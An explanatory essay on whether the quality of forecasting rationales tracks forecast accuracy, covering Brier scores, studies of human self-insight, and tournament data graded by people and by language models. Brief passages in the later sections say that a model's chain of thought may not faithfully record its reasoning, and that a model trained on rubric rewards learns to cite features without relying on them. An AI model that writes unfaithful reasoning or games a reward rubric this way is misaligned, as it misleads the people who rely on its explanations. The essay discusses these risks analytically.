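# Forecasting and advisory rationales: when convincing reasons do not track accuracy

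## What is a rationale, and what can be asked of it?

A forecast states how likely a future event is, usually as a probability, such as a 70% chance that a treaty takes effect by December. A rationale is the written reasons given for it. Intelligence analysts, entrants in forecasting tournaments and, increasingly, AI systems write rationales. The word also covers the reasons given for a recommendation, such as the written thesis for why an investment committee should buy an asset.

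Readers often have little besides the rationale to judge a forecast by. The event hasn't happened yet and the forecaster may have no track record, so readers use the reasons to decide whether the forecaster seems to know the subject. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* that people can often tell when an explanation sounds detailed or persuasive, but a persuasive explanation can come with a poor forecast. Researchers can measure how often this happens once they have a way to score the forecasts.

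### Scoring the number

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast made with certainty scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Brier (1950) introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice as large.

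Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he worried about forecasters who studied the scoring system harder than they studied the weather. He called this "playing the system", and he wanted a score that would never tempt anyone to state something other than their real belief. Squared error does the job. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q. The score to expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

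The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when the stated probability q equals the believed probability p. Someone who believes 70% can expect a squared error of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%. Without the squaring, the same person can expect an error of 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%, which rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters cannot expect a better score from stating a probability other than the one they believe.

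Calibration, a different virtue, is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency of events. Of all the things a forecaster called 70% likely, about 70% should happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve and doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about forecasts from climate records, which are calibrated by construction but often too spread out to be informative. A forecaster's Brier score improves with calibration and also with moving away from the average when there is good reason to.

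### Why one outcome says so little

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% and another, overconfident, says 90%. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster scores 0.01 and the better forecaster scores 0.09, where lower is better. So the overconfident forecaster has a seven in ten chance of winning on any single question of this kind. Over a hundred independent questions like this, the overconfident forecaster's average settles near 0.25 and the better forecaster's near 0.21, and the overconfident forecaster leads only about one time in a hundred.

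Researchers therefore compare either single forecasts (the forecast level) or averages over many forecasts by the same person or model (the forecaster level). Averaging removes much of the luck. Karvetski and colleagues say this is why their measures of reasoning are far more closely related to forecasters' averages than to single forecasts.

Average scores also mislead when people answer different questions. Someone who forecasts rain only for a desert's dry season will have a good Brier score, even with little skill. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations. When forecasters choose their own questions, comparing each forecast with the crowd's partly corrects for this. Karvetski and colleagues take the median of the eleven preceding forecasts by other people and subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the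 median's.

A careful argument that an event has a 10% chance of happening may still have been right even if the event happens.

### Three properties of an explained forecast

A grader is the person or model that scores a rationale, and the score is the rationale's rated quality. A grader can assign it the day the rationale is written, regardless of the outcome. Accuracy is a property of the probability and can't be measured until the outcome is known. Faithfulness is the degree to which the rationale reports what actually produced the judgment. The three are not necessarily correlated, though readers tend to assume they are.

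Suppose forecasters are asked whether a city's new tram line will carry paying passengers before 1 July. The line opens on 20 August, so the answer is no.

Anna said 85%. She wrote: "Seven of the nine comparable lines opened by the date announced six months ahead. Test runs began on schedule and the operator has hired its drivers. The main risk is the signalling certificate." A grader would rate the quality of this rationale highly, but her answer has neither of the other properties. Her number came from a friend at city hall who sounded cheerful, and she looked up the nine lines afterwards. Her Brier score is 0.72.

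Ben said 10%, which scored 0.01, and wrote, "The mayor is unpopular and it has been a wet spring." This is a bad rationale, and it isn't why he said 10%, since he copied the crowd's number from the screen.

Clara said 80% and gave this rationale: "I cycled past the depot, the trams looked finished, and I have a good feeling about it." No grader would give it high marks, and her forecast scored a poor 0.64. But every word of the rationale is true, and it gives her actual reasons for saying 80%.

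Anna's text is a post-hoc justification, meaning that she composed the reasons to support a judgment she had already reached by other means. The count of nine tram lines is still a fact that a reader can check and use. But the reader can't infer from the text how Anna thinks, or expect her next forecast to rest on the same care.

In meteorology, Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) drew a related distinction between consistency (the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment), quality (the match between forecasts and observations), and value to the people who use the forecasts. Murphy's "quality" is close to accuracy and does not depend on how well a rationale reads. His "consistency" resembles faithfulness, but it concerns the number rather than the reasons. Brooks and Doswell (1996) left consistency out of their study because they had no access to the forecasters'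 judgments, which they said is typical. Faithfulness is hard to assess for the same reason.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting programme run by the American policy research organisation RAND, had collected 200,901 forecasts and 183,752 rationales by the time it closed. Its leaderboards ranked people on accuracy alone. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* invited forecasters to share considerations that had significantly affected their forecast, which amounts to a request for faithfulness. But the programme's standard for a high-quality rationale was a clear, succinct summary of the forecaster's view with some sign of outside research. A moderator can check whether a rationale meets that standard by reading it, but no one can tell from reading it whether the stated considerations were the ones that affected the forecast.

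RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* credits Joseph Matveyenko with the top accuracy score from May through September in one of the initiative's small tournaments, and Chris Adams with the best rationale in September. Two people over different periods can't show whether skill at forecasting and skill at writing rationales diverge, and RAND praised both men for both. But Adams described one way they could diverge. He said he sometimes held the right view with too little confidence, which hurt his Brier score.

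### Why ask for reasons at all

Because a rationale can mislead in so many ways, a reader might prefer just the number and the track record behind it. The US intelligence community tried something like this in 2010, when it started an internal prediction market, in which participants trade on events and the price serves as a probability. The market drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people and was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Yet by one insider's estimate, only 10 to 20 finished reports cited it, and its funding expired in 2020.

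Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Sixty percent cited bureaucratic politics and 56% cited decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it.

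The remark about logic sums up the case for rationales, but only one person made it. Only 8% of the interviewees blamed a lack of transparency, and many thought that a powerful sponsor would have helped the market more than anything else. So the interviews are decent evidence that officials are unsure what to do when given only a number, but they only weakly support the idea that officials would have used the numbers if they had also been given reasons.

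The essay *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* describes a mismatch between the question strategists ask, "should we do X?", and the one forecasters answer, "will Y happen?" It adds that a good average record means little to someone who faces a single high-stakes decision. This is a problem because the average record is the best available evidence of accuracy.

Rationales can be criticised and reused, and these are better arguments for them than the comfort of officials. A reader who doubts Anna's 85% can object that two of her nine tram lines were extensions of old ones, remove them and recalculate. Without her reasons, the reader could only offer another number. The next question about a tram line can start from the same list. A small quantitative model serves both purposes better than prose, because a reader can change one input and see how the answer changes.

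Reasons also help people combine forecasts. Suppose three analysts each say 70%. If each started from even odds and found independent evidence, their odds multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If all three read the same memo, the combined forecast should still be 70%. The analysts give the same numbers in both cases, so a reader could distinguish the cases only from the rationales.

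However, rationales take time to write. Tournaments often pose thirty questions or more, and an entrant who wants to win will spend a spare hour on another forecast before spending it on an explanation. Many forecasts, such as weather forecasts, are useful as bare numbers. Even without a track record, a bare number can show that opinion has shifted or that two groups disagree, which helps people decide where reasons would be worth the effort. Sceptics add that some of the demand for rationales comes from distrust of the forecast, which more text may not fix. These objections are fair for weather, where the track record is long and people know how to act on a forecast, but a one-off decision about a war or a merger has neither advantage.

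### When machines write the reasons, or grade them

The argument about the effort of writing rationales is weaker when a machine writes them. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and assign probabilities to events. Dan Schwarz, whose company FutureSearch builds forecasters based on language models, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that such systems have overtaken superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments.

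Most current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of the model's thinking, but, as with Anna's rationale, it may not be a faithful one.

Language models can also grade rationales. A model used this way, called a language-model judge, receives a rationale and some instructions and returns a score. Karvetski and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o check 55,463 rationales for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as the use of past frequencies or signs of extreme confidence. This cost about $400, far less than any panel of human readers would cost.

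Because grading rationales is cheap, it is tempting to train models on the grades too. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is given a reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. For a forecasting model, an outcome reward depends on how the forecast scored once the event resolved, while a rubric reward depends on how the reasoning scored on a list of criteria. The outcome reward is noisy, for the reasons above, and may take months to arrive on a new question, whereas the rubric reward is available in seconds.

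A measure that becomes a target stops measuring well, a danger known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a rubric gives points for citing a past frequency because good forecasters tend to cite one. A model trained on that rubric will learn to cite past frequencies whether or not its probability depends on them. Brier had the same worry about weather forecasters in 1950 and could address it for probabilities by scoring them with a squared error, but a rubric for prose offers no such protection.

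## Do human forecasters know what drove their forecasts?

Anna, who forecast the tram line, knew that her 85% came from a cheerful friend at city hall. But a forecaster can also write an unfaithful rationale sincerely, if they are wrong about where their number came from. Psychologists have studied this mistake for decades, often by changing something that influences people's judgments and checking whether those people mention it.

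*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reported a series of such experiments. In one, 81 students memorised word pairs and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Memorising "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Eight pairs of this kind doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall almost all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. In another experiment, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it.

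In one of the experiments, sixty students predicted how the average student would behave in three psychology experiments. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen participant had behaved. This strongly influenced their estimates for some experiments and had no effect for others, yet they reported relying on it moderately every time. A forecaster who sees the crowd's median before choosing a number is in much the same position.

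Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how they made it. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague had participants read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee. The participants rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who had never seen the file guessed the effects. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly.

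Each of those correlations rests on only five details, too few to distinguish no insight from moderate insight, and critics who reanalysed the data found signs of insight. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. In the word experiment, about half of those who gave a target answer after learning its word pair would have given it anyway. Even for the other half, "my mother uses it" may be part of the true explanation, because a slight prompt works best when the answer already comes to mind easily.

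### Explaining a choice that never happened

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to avoid some of these problems. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they mentioned later are included. The researchers call this choice blindness.

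Many people then justified a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really picked, so some memory of the original choice survived. Three raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, scored the explanations for emotion, detail and confidence. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. This suggests that detail and a confident tone are poor signs that a rationale is faithful.

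The results don't show that people also invent their reasons for choices they really made, though Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility as a radical reading. Choosing quickly between strangers' faces is also very different from forecasting, and someone who has spent an hour researching a question would presumably notice a swapped answer more often. However, *Choice blindness in financial decision making* notes that many participants in such experiments miss the swap even when researchers account for attention and engagement.

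### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

Expert judgment allows a more quantitative test. A researcher gives an expert many cases described by the same cues (pieces of information) and collects the judgments. The researcher then runs a regression, which calculates the cue weights that best reproduce those judgments. The expert separately states how much weight they gave each cue. Suppose David forecasts whether four tram lines will open on time, knowing only two things about each.

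| Test runs on schedule? | Mayor has promised the date? | David's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82% |
| Yes | No | 48% |
| No | Yes | 68% |
| No | No | 42% |

David's forecasts average 65% when the test runs are on schedule and 55% when they aren't, a difference of 10 points. They average 75% with the mayor's promise and 45% without it, a difference of 30 points. If each cue counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, the regression gives

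forecast = 40 + 10 × (test runs) + 30 × (promise)

The fitted weights are 25% for the test runs and 75% for the mayor. If David says he relied 70% on the test runs and 30% on the mayor, he is badly wrong about what drove his forecasts, though he may be sincere.

The formula misses each forecast by two points. Perhaps David is a little inconsistent, or he gives the mayor's promise more weight when the test runs are going well, since it adds 34 points then and only 26 otherwise. The two cues account for 98% of the variance in his forecasts. Researchers usually treat this share as a measure of how consistently a judge uses the cues (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021).

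*Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) applied the idea to two stockbrokers. They rated 128 invented companies as stocks to buy or avoid, according to how likely the price was to rise substantially within 6 to 12 months. Eleven two-valued cues, including profit margin trend and price-earnings ratio, described each company. Afterwards the brokers divided 100 points among the cues to show how much each had mattered. One broker's points were extremely close to the fitted weights, and the other's were less accurate.

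The more accurate broker had picked the eleven cues himself and given an elaborate rationale for including each one, but five of them had no statistically detectable effect on his ratings by themselves. One of the five, the number of shares outstanding, had no detectable effect even in combination with other cues.

The brokers' apparent insight also depends on how a cue's importance is measured. Slovic tried a second measure, each cue's share of the variance, which squares the effects and so exaggerates the large ones. By that measure, David's fitted weights would be 10% and 90% instead of 25% and 75%. Both brokers' stated weights were far from their variance shares. Slovic took this as support for the unsquared measure, because he thought experts should have some insight into their own weighting. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes some insight, so anyone who accepts it can't also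 use the first broker's close match as independent evidence of insight.

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the literature in 1971 and concluded that every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights. Nisbett and Wilson read the same review but were more struck that almost all the studies had found at least some agreement. They suggested that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists learn formal rules for weighing evidence and can recite them without examining their own thinking. A researcher could test this by asking experts for their weights before they see any cases, or by asking what weights a colleague would use. Similarly, a forecaster who has learned to start from past frequencies will say so in the rationale. The statement may be true, but the forecaster could as easily be repeating the training manual as remembering how they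 made the forecast.

Doctors do not seem to recognise their own habits either. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes 32 British family doctors who tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one researchers had fitted to their decisions. So a doctor's failure to recognise the fitted policy is weak evidence that it misdescribes the doctor's decisions.

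But the fitted weights can be wrong too. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare a statistical reconstruction of a judge's policy with a verbal one, so an error in either will look like a lack of insight. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, add that the classic studies often required more than a hundred judgments, which may have tired people into using simpler strategies than usual. If two cues always rise and fall together, as a president's approval rating and the party's polling nearly do, regression cannot show which of them a forecaster relied on.

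### When people do know

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, reran this kind of test with better methods and got a much more favourable result. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes, or two films, that differed in nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes, but only about 40% of these participants did. The rest used shortcuts, such as attending to a single attribute, so the researchers fitted each person's choices with a model that allowed for shortcuts.

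The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which made their weights easy to report because they only had to name it. Excluding people who used only one attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a self-report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Morris and colleagues ran a harder version of that test, in which they showed observers every choice a participant had made and paid the observers for accuracy. The participants were still more accurate about themselves, which suggests they knew something even a well-informed outsider could not infer.

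In contrast, a student thesis by Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named what mattered most in their own food choices, compared with about 11% expected from guessing at random among nine attributes. But Farber estimated each person's true ranking from only 27 choices, so many of the mismatches may be errors in the estimate, and the study by Morris and colleagues deserves more weight.

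The new evidence doesn't overturn the stockings experiment. Participants choosing a home could see all nine attributes, and each was a sensible reason for a choice. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to identify their reasons correctly in such cases, if only because the true causes are also the plausible ones. The new evidence shows that people also have some knowledge of how they weigh the attributes, but not that they would notice an influence missing from the list, such as the order of the options.

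The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had already offered a way to reconcile such findings in the 1980s. They argued that people can reliably report what they are attending to during a task if they just think aloud. Someone multiplying 24 by 36, for example, can say each intermediate result as it comes. Reports are less reliable when people answer from memory, and worse still when they are asked why they did something, because they start to theorise. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people to explain their behaviour afterwards, and acknowledged that people might do better if interrupted mid-thought. Slovic describes an early success of the think-aloud method, in which the psychologist Benjamin Kleinmuntz recorded clinicians talking through their diagnoses and built a computer program that simulated their reasoning.

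A forecaster's working notes are therefore probably more faithful than a rationale written after the number is settled. But notes, like any other report, will leave out anything that influenced the forecast without the forecaster thinking about it, as the crowd's median might.

### Reasons made for other people

In 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed an explanation for why people give reasons so fluently when they often don't know what caused their judgments. According to their argumentative theory of reasoning, humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's attempts at persuasion. This would explain why people collect arguments for their own side, why they criticize other people's arguments more sharply than their own, and why groups that argue about a logic puzzle solve it far more often than individuals do.

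If the theory is right, rationales will tend to be one-sided, authors will stop looking for reasons once they have enough to satisfy the expected reader, and other people will find the flaws faster than the author does. There is also no reason to expect rationales to reflect what led to the forecast, since a good argument can persuade a listener regardless of where the speaker got the idea.

Critics, among them the psychologist Jonathan Evans, object that people also reason to think through possibilities before they act. For example, a forecaster with nobody to persuade might list the ways a treaty could fail, then lower their forecast from 70% to 55%. Mercier and Sperber can reply that the forecaster is anticipating an opponent's objections, but a theory that can explain this case so easily is hard to test. People may also write one-sided rationales simply because they mostly remember the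 evidence for what they believe. The theory is good at predicting what written rationales will be like, but less good at explaining how people arrive at a probability.

### What a sincere forecaster can leave out

None of these experiments tested tournament forecasters at their usual work. The regression method would be hard to use on them, because questions about elections, wars and interest rates share few cues. The most similar people tested were Slovic's brokers and the students who predicted other students' behaviour. Judging from this evidence, forecasters are probably moderately good at ranking the considerations they consciously compared, and poor at noticing what set their starting point.

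Suppose a forecaster sees that the crowd's median is 60%, reads about a strike, and forecasts 55%. Her rationale discusses only the strike. Her account of how the strike changed her forecast may be correct, but the strike explains only five points of the forecast, and the crowd's median explains most of the rest. If she doesn't realize this, asking her to be honest won't correct the omission.

Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Slovic retells the story of a radiologist famous for his diagnoses. When someone asked him why a shadow on an X-ray was a cancer, he answered, "Because it looks like it!" That rationale is useless and a grader would score it low, but the diagnosis could still be excellent. A forecaster who has followed one country's parliament for twenty years may likewise sense that a government is about to fall and honestly be unable to offer more than a few stock phrases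 in support.

Kahneman and Klein, who came to the subject from opposing schools, agreed that how an intuition feels is not a reliable guide to its accuracy. They recommend asking whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Meteorologists find out every day whether it rained, while someone who forecasts coups may wait years for feedback, so the coup forecaster's hunches deserve much less trust.

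## Do better-rated rationales come with more accurate forecasts?

A rationale can help a reader even if it doesn't reflect how the forecaster reached the forecast. If good forecasters tend to write good rationales, a reader with no other information could find the better forecast by choosing the better rationale. Forecasting tournaments are the best place to check this, because thousands of people have entered probabilities with written reasons and the questions have since resolved.

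### What accurate forecasters write

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*) collected 55,099 forecasts from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and compared the writing of the 500 most accurate forecasters with that of the 500 least accurate. The accurate group wrote more, used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often, hedged more and wrote more about the past. The inaccurate group used more emotional language and wrote more about the present and future. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were typical of the accurate group, and "it will be" was typical of the inaccurate group. A program trained on the text alone put people in the right group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 65% when the researchers widened each group to 1,000, which brought in more middling forecasters.

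In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, which a journal published under another title in 2022, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues looked for two habits in particular. The first was using comparison classes, or sets of similar past cases. When a tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, and another noted that the last known such launch was in 2017. Only the second remark could be used to estimate a rough frequency. The second habit was dialectical complexity, which is roughly how often a writer raises a real counterpoint, for example with "however". Top forecasters scored higher on both. Training and teamwork, which made people more accurate, also made their rationales read more like those of top forecasters.

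These studies show how good forecasters write, but not whether readers prefer that kind of writing. *Assessing objective recommendation quality through political forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) compared users' ratings of comments on a large forecasting platform with whether the comments changed and improved other people's forecasts. Raters favoured comments about business dealings and material things, but the study found these no more useful than others. Comments that improved forecasts were more likely to contain complex sentences. Still, a comment can help its reader even when its author's own forecast is poor, as Anna's list of nine tram lines might.

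Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving geopolitical forecasts with 100 brains and one computer*, addressed the question more directly by trying to predict which of 1,530 forecasts would prove right. Their forty-odd predictors included outside readers' ratings of how convincing each rationale was. According to Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, the most useful predictors were how extreme the probability was and how far it lay from the group's average, followed by linguistic features of the rationale. Martin does not single out convincingness, which is at most weak evidence that the ratings added little. The 2024 study also had 153 people forecast the same ten events, so a predictor could look useful because it happened to suit two or three of those events.

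### Sixty patterns and one score

Karvetski and colleagues' much larger 2026 study used data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The data include 424,764 rationales from the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, but many give no reasons. The stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. GPT-4o scored the remaining 55,463, half of which have 35 words or fewer.

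The researchers wrote descriptions of the sixty patterns before scoring the full set, and predicted whether each would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. They expected "statistical reasoning" (such as working out a past frequency) to go with better forecasts, and "simplification bias" (reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view) to go with worse ones. GPT-4o scored each rationale on every pattern, giving 0 for no evidence, 1 for some evidence and 2 for clear evidence. By these scores, 77% of the rationales contained causal reasoning and only 19% contained statistical reasoning.

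Ten patterns were too rare to use. The researchers combined the other fifty into a composite score using LASSO, a form of regression that gives unhelpful predictors a weight of zero. For single forecasts, nineteen patterns kept some weight, and the largest terms are:

composite = −0.045 + 0.023 × (probability matches rationale) − 0.019 × (extreme confidence) + 0.011 × (inevitable or impossible) − 0.010 × (confirmation bias) + …

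The formula predicts how many Brier points better a forecast will be than the crowd's median. It measures each pattern in standard deviations from its average, so a rationale that is average on every pattern should come with a forecast 0.045 points worse than the crowd's. One more standard deviation of extreme confidence makes the predicted forecast another 0.019 points worse. The researchers fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every question.

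The composite's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters' averages over a season, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers combined older text-analysis tools in the same way, including the comparison-class detector from 2022, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39. Among the patterns with a clear relationship to accuracy, more than 90% matched the predicted direction.

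Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched GPT-4o's judgments of whether a pattern was present 82% of the time, and a composite built from Gemini's scores did about as well. But the scores do depend on the prompt. When GPT-4o scored one pattern at a time, instead of all sixty together, it marked a clear mismatch between probability and rationale in 497 of 500 cases. Having the whole list in the prompt apparently helps the model distinguish the patterns.

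### What the human raters rewarded

In the tournament's final season, the organisers showed selected rationales as tips to forecasters on a parallel platform, who rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. These raters weren't novices and had already made forecasts on the same questions. Their rubric was CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the Good Judgment Project's training whose items include comparison classes, statistical models, the incentives of key players, and unlikely but consequential events.

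Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 of these rationales, each with at least three ratings. A rationale's average rating correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast, compared with 0.23 for the composite on the same rationales. When averaged by forecaster, the correlations were 0.40 for ratings and 0.50 for the composite. Only 141 forecasters had ten or more rated rationales, so this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.097). The gap was wider among the 409 forecasters with at least one rated rationale (0.26 and 0.42), and too large to attribute to chance.

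The raters mostly favored longer and more factual rationales. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with how factual GPT-4o judged the rationale to be, and 0.62 with its length, measured as the square root of the word count so that a few very long texts wouldn't dominate. Length was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.03).

The raters' other preferences fit what accurate forecasters write. They liked concrete reasoning and attention to deadlines, and they disliked vagueness, gut feeling and one-sided evidence. But they misjudged how much each feature matters. The researchers ran two regressions on the same list of features, one to predict ratings and one to predict accuracy. Extreme confidence had the largest weight in predicting accuracy, and that weight was negative, but it had almost no weight in predicting ratings. Across all the features, the two sets of weights correlated at only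 0.06.

Suppose one forecaster writes 200 words about the history of a peace process, with dates and names, and concludes that the parties will certainly sign. Another writes 40 words and concludes that they probably will. These raters would tend to prefer the first rationale, although its length is unrelated to its accuracy and its certainty is a warning sign.

The raters also disagreed with one another. Among pairs who had read at least 100 of the same rationales, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.33, and the two raters agreed on whether a rationale deserved more than 3 out of 5 only 69% of the time. The two language models agreed 82% of the time, but they were deciding whether a described pattern was present, which is easier to agree on than overall usefulness.

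Disagreement explains little of the 0.07, though. Each rationale had about eleven ratings on average, and the quirks of individual raters largely cancel out in an average of eleven. If any two raters have a correlation of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is 0.84 when r is 0.33 and k is 11. Correcting for the remaining noise would raise the correlation with accuracy only from 0.07 to about 0.08. As a group, the raters had a fairly stable idea of what a good rationale looks like, and it had little to do with whether the forecast was accurate. By the same arithmetic, one reader alone would reach about 0.04.

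### Was the comparison fair?

The human raters had a harder task than GPT-4o because they saw the rationale without the probability, while GPT-4o saw the question, the date, the probability and the rationale. In one example from the paper, a forecaster on 20 December 2013 gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year, and explained that time was running out. Someone reading only the explanation can tell that the forecaster was doubtful, but not whether the forecast was 2% or 20%.

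The largest positive weight in the composite belongs to the match between the probability and the rationale, which the human raters could not judge because they did not see the probability. The results of Shinitzky and colleagues suggest that the probability is also informative on its own. Karvetski and colleagues tried six variations of their instructions to the model, all of which included the probability, so it's unclear how much of the composite's 0.23 comes from the text. Rerunning the model without the probability would be an easy experiment. Showing the probability to the human raters would be an even better one, since most readers of forecasts see it.

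The researchers also chose the composite's weights by checking which patterns had gone with accurate forecasts in the first three seasons. Nobody adjusted the raters' judgments in this way, and the checklist they applied didn't indicate that overconfidence should count for more than length. The gap between 0.07 and 0.23 therefore reflects the value of learning from outcomes at least as much as any difference in how well people and language models read.

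A more worrying possibility is that GPT-4o's ratings reflect the outcomes of the questions. Its training data ran to October 2023, years after the tournament's questions had resolved, so it might have found more bias in rationales for forecasts that turned out to be wrong. The weights may be a sign of this. "Extreme confidence" counts against a forecast, while "inevitable or impossible" counts in its favour, though the two descriptions overlap heavily. A model trained on the outcomes might apply the first label to confident forecasts that failed and the second to those that came true. But this pattern could also arise without hindsight, because some events really are close to impossible, such as reviving six-country talks over Christmas.

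To deal with the memory problem, the researchers applied their formula, without refitting it, to an experiment whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. Participants forecast quantities instead of yes-or-no events, giving the values they thought the answer had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The researchers ranked each forecast against the others on the same question. The composite correlated with accuracy at 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters' averages, close to the 0.19 and 0.51 from the full tournament data, so hindsight can't explain most of the composite's success.

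The human ratings tracked accuracy much better this time. Participants had rated how helpful one another's rationales were in updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 rationales, these ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly higher than the composite's. For the averages of 2,221 individual forecasters, the correlation was 0.33, well below the composite's 0.46.

Several things could explain the jump from 0.07 to 0.19. It may be better to ask raters whether a rationale helped than whether it followed a checklist. Questions with numerical answers also show how close each forecast came, which yes-or-no questions do not. The researchers don't say whether these raters saw the forecasts, and if they did, they could have marked down numbers that looked absurd. All the ratings also concern just 24 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have changed the result even with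 many rationales. The raters' tastes had hardly changed, though, and length was again among the best predictors of a high rating, with a correlation of 0.53.

For single forecasts, neither method is reliably better. The case for the composite is stronger when a reader has many rationales by the same person, because it did better in both datasets.

### What the correlations are worth to a reader

Imagine a reader who has two forecasts and trusts the one with the better-rated rationale. If the correlation between ratings and accuracy is r, the chance that this forecast is also the more accurate one is about

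1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula is exact only when both quantities follow bell curves, and Brier scores don't, so the percentages below are approximate.

| Basis for choosing | Single forecast: correlation | Chance of choosing the better one | Forecaster's average: correlation | Chance of choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, 2011–2015 tournament | 0.07 | 52% | 0.40 | 63% |
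| Composite, same rationales | 0.23 | 57% | 0.50 | 67% |
| Human ratings, 2025 questions | 0.19 | 56% | 0.33 | 61% |
| Composite, same rationales | 0.16 | 55% | 0.46 | 65% |

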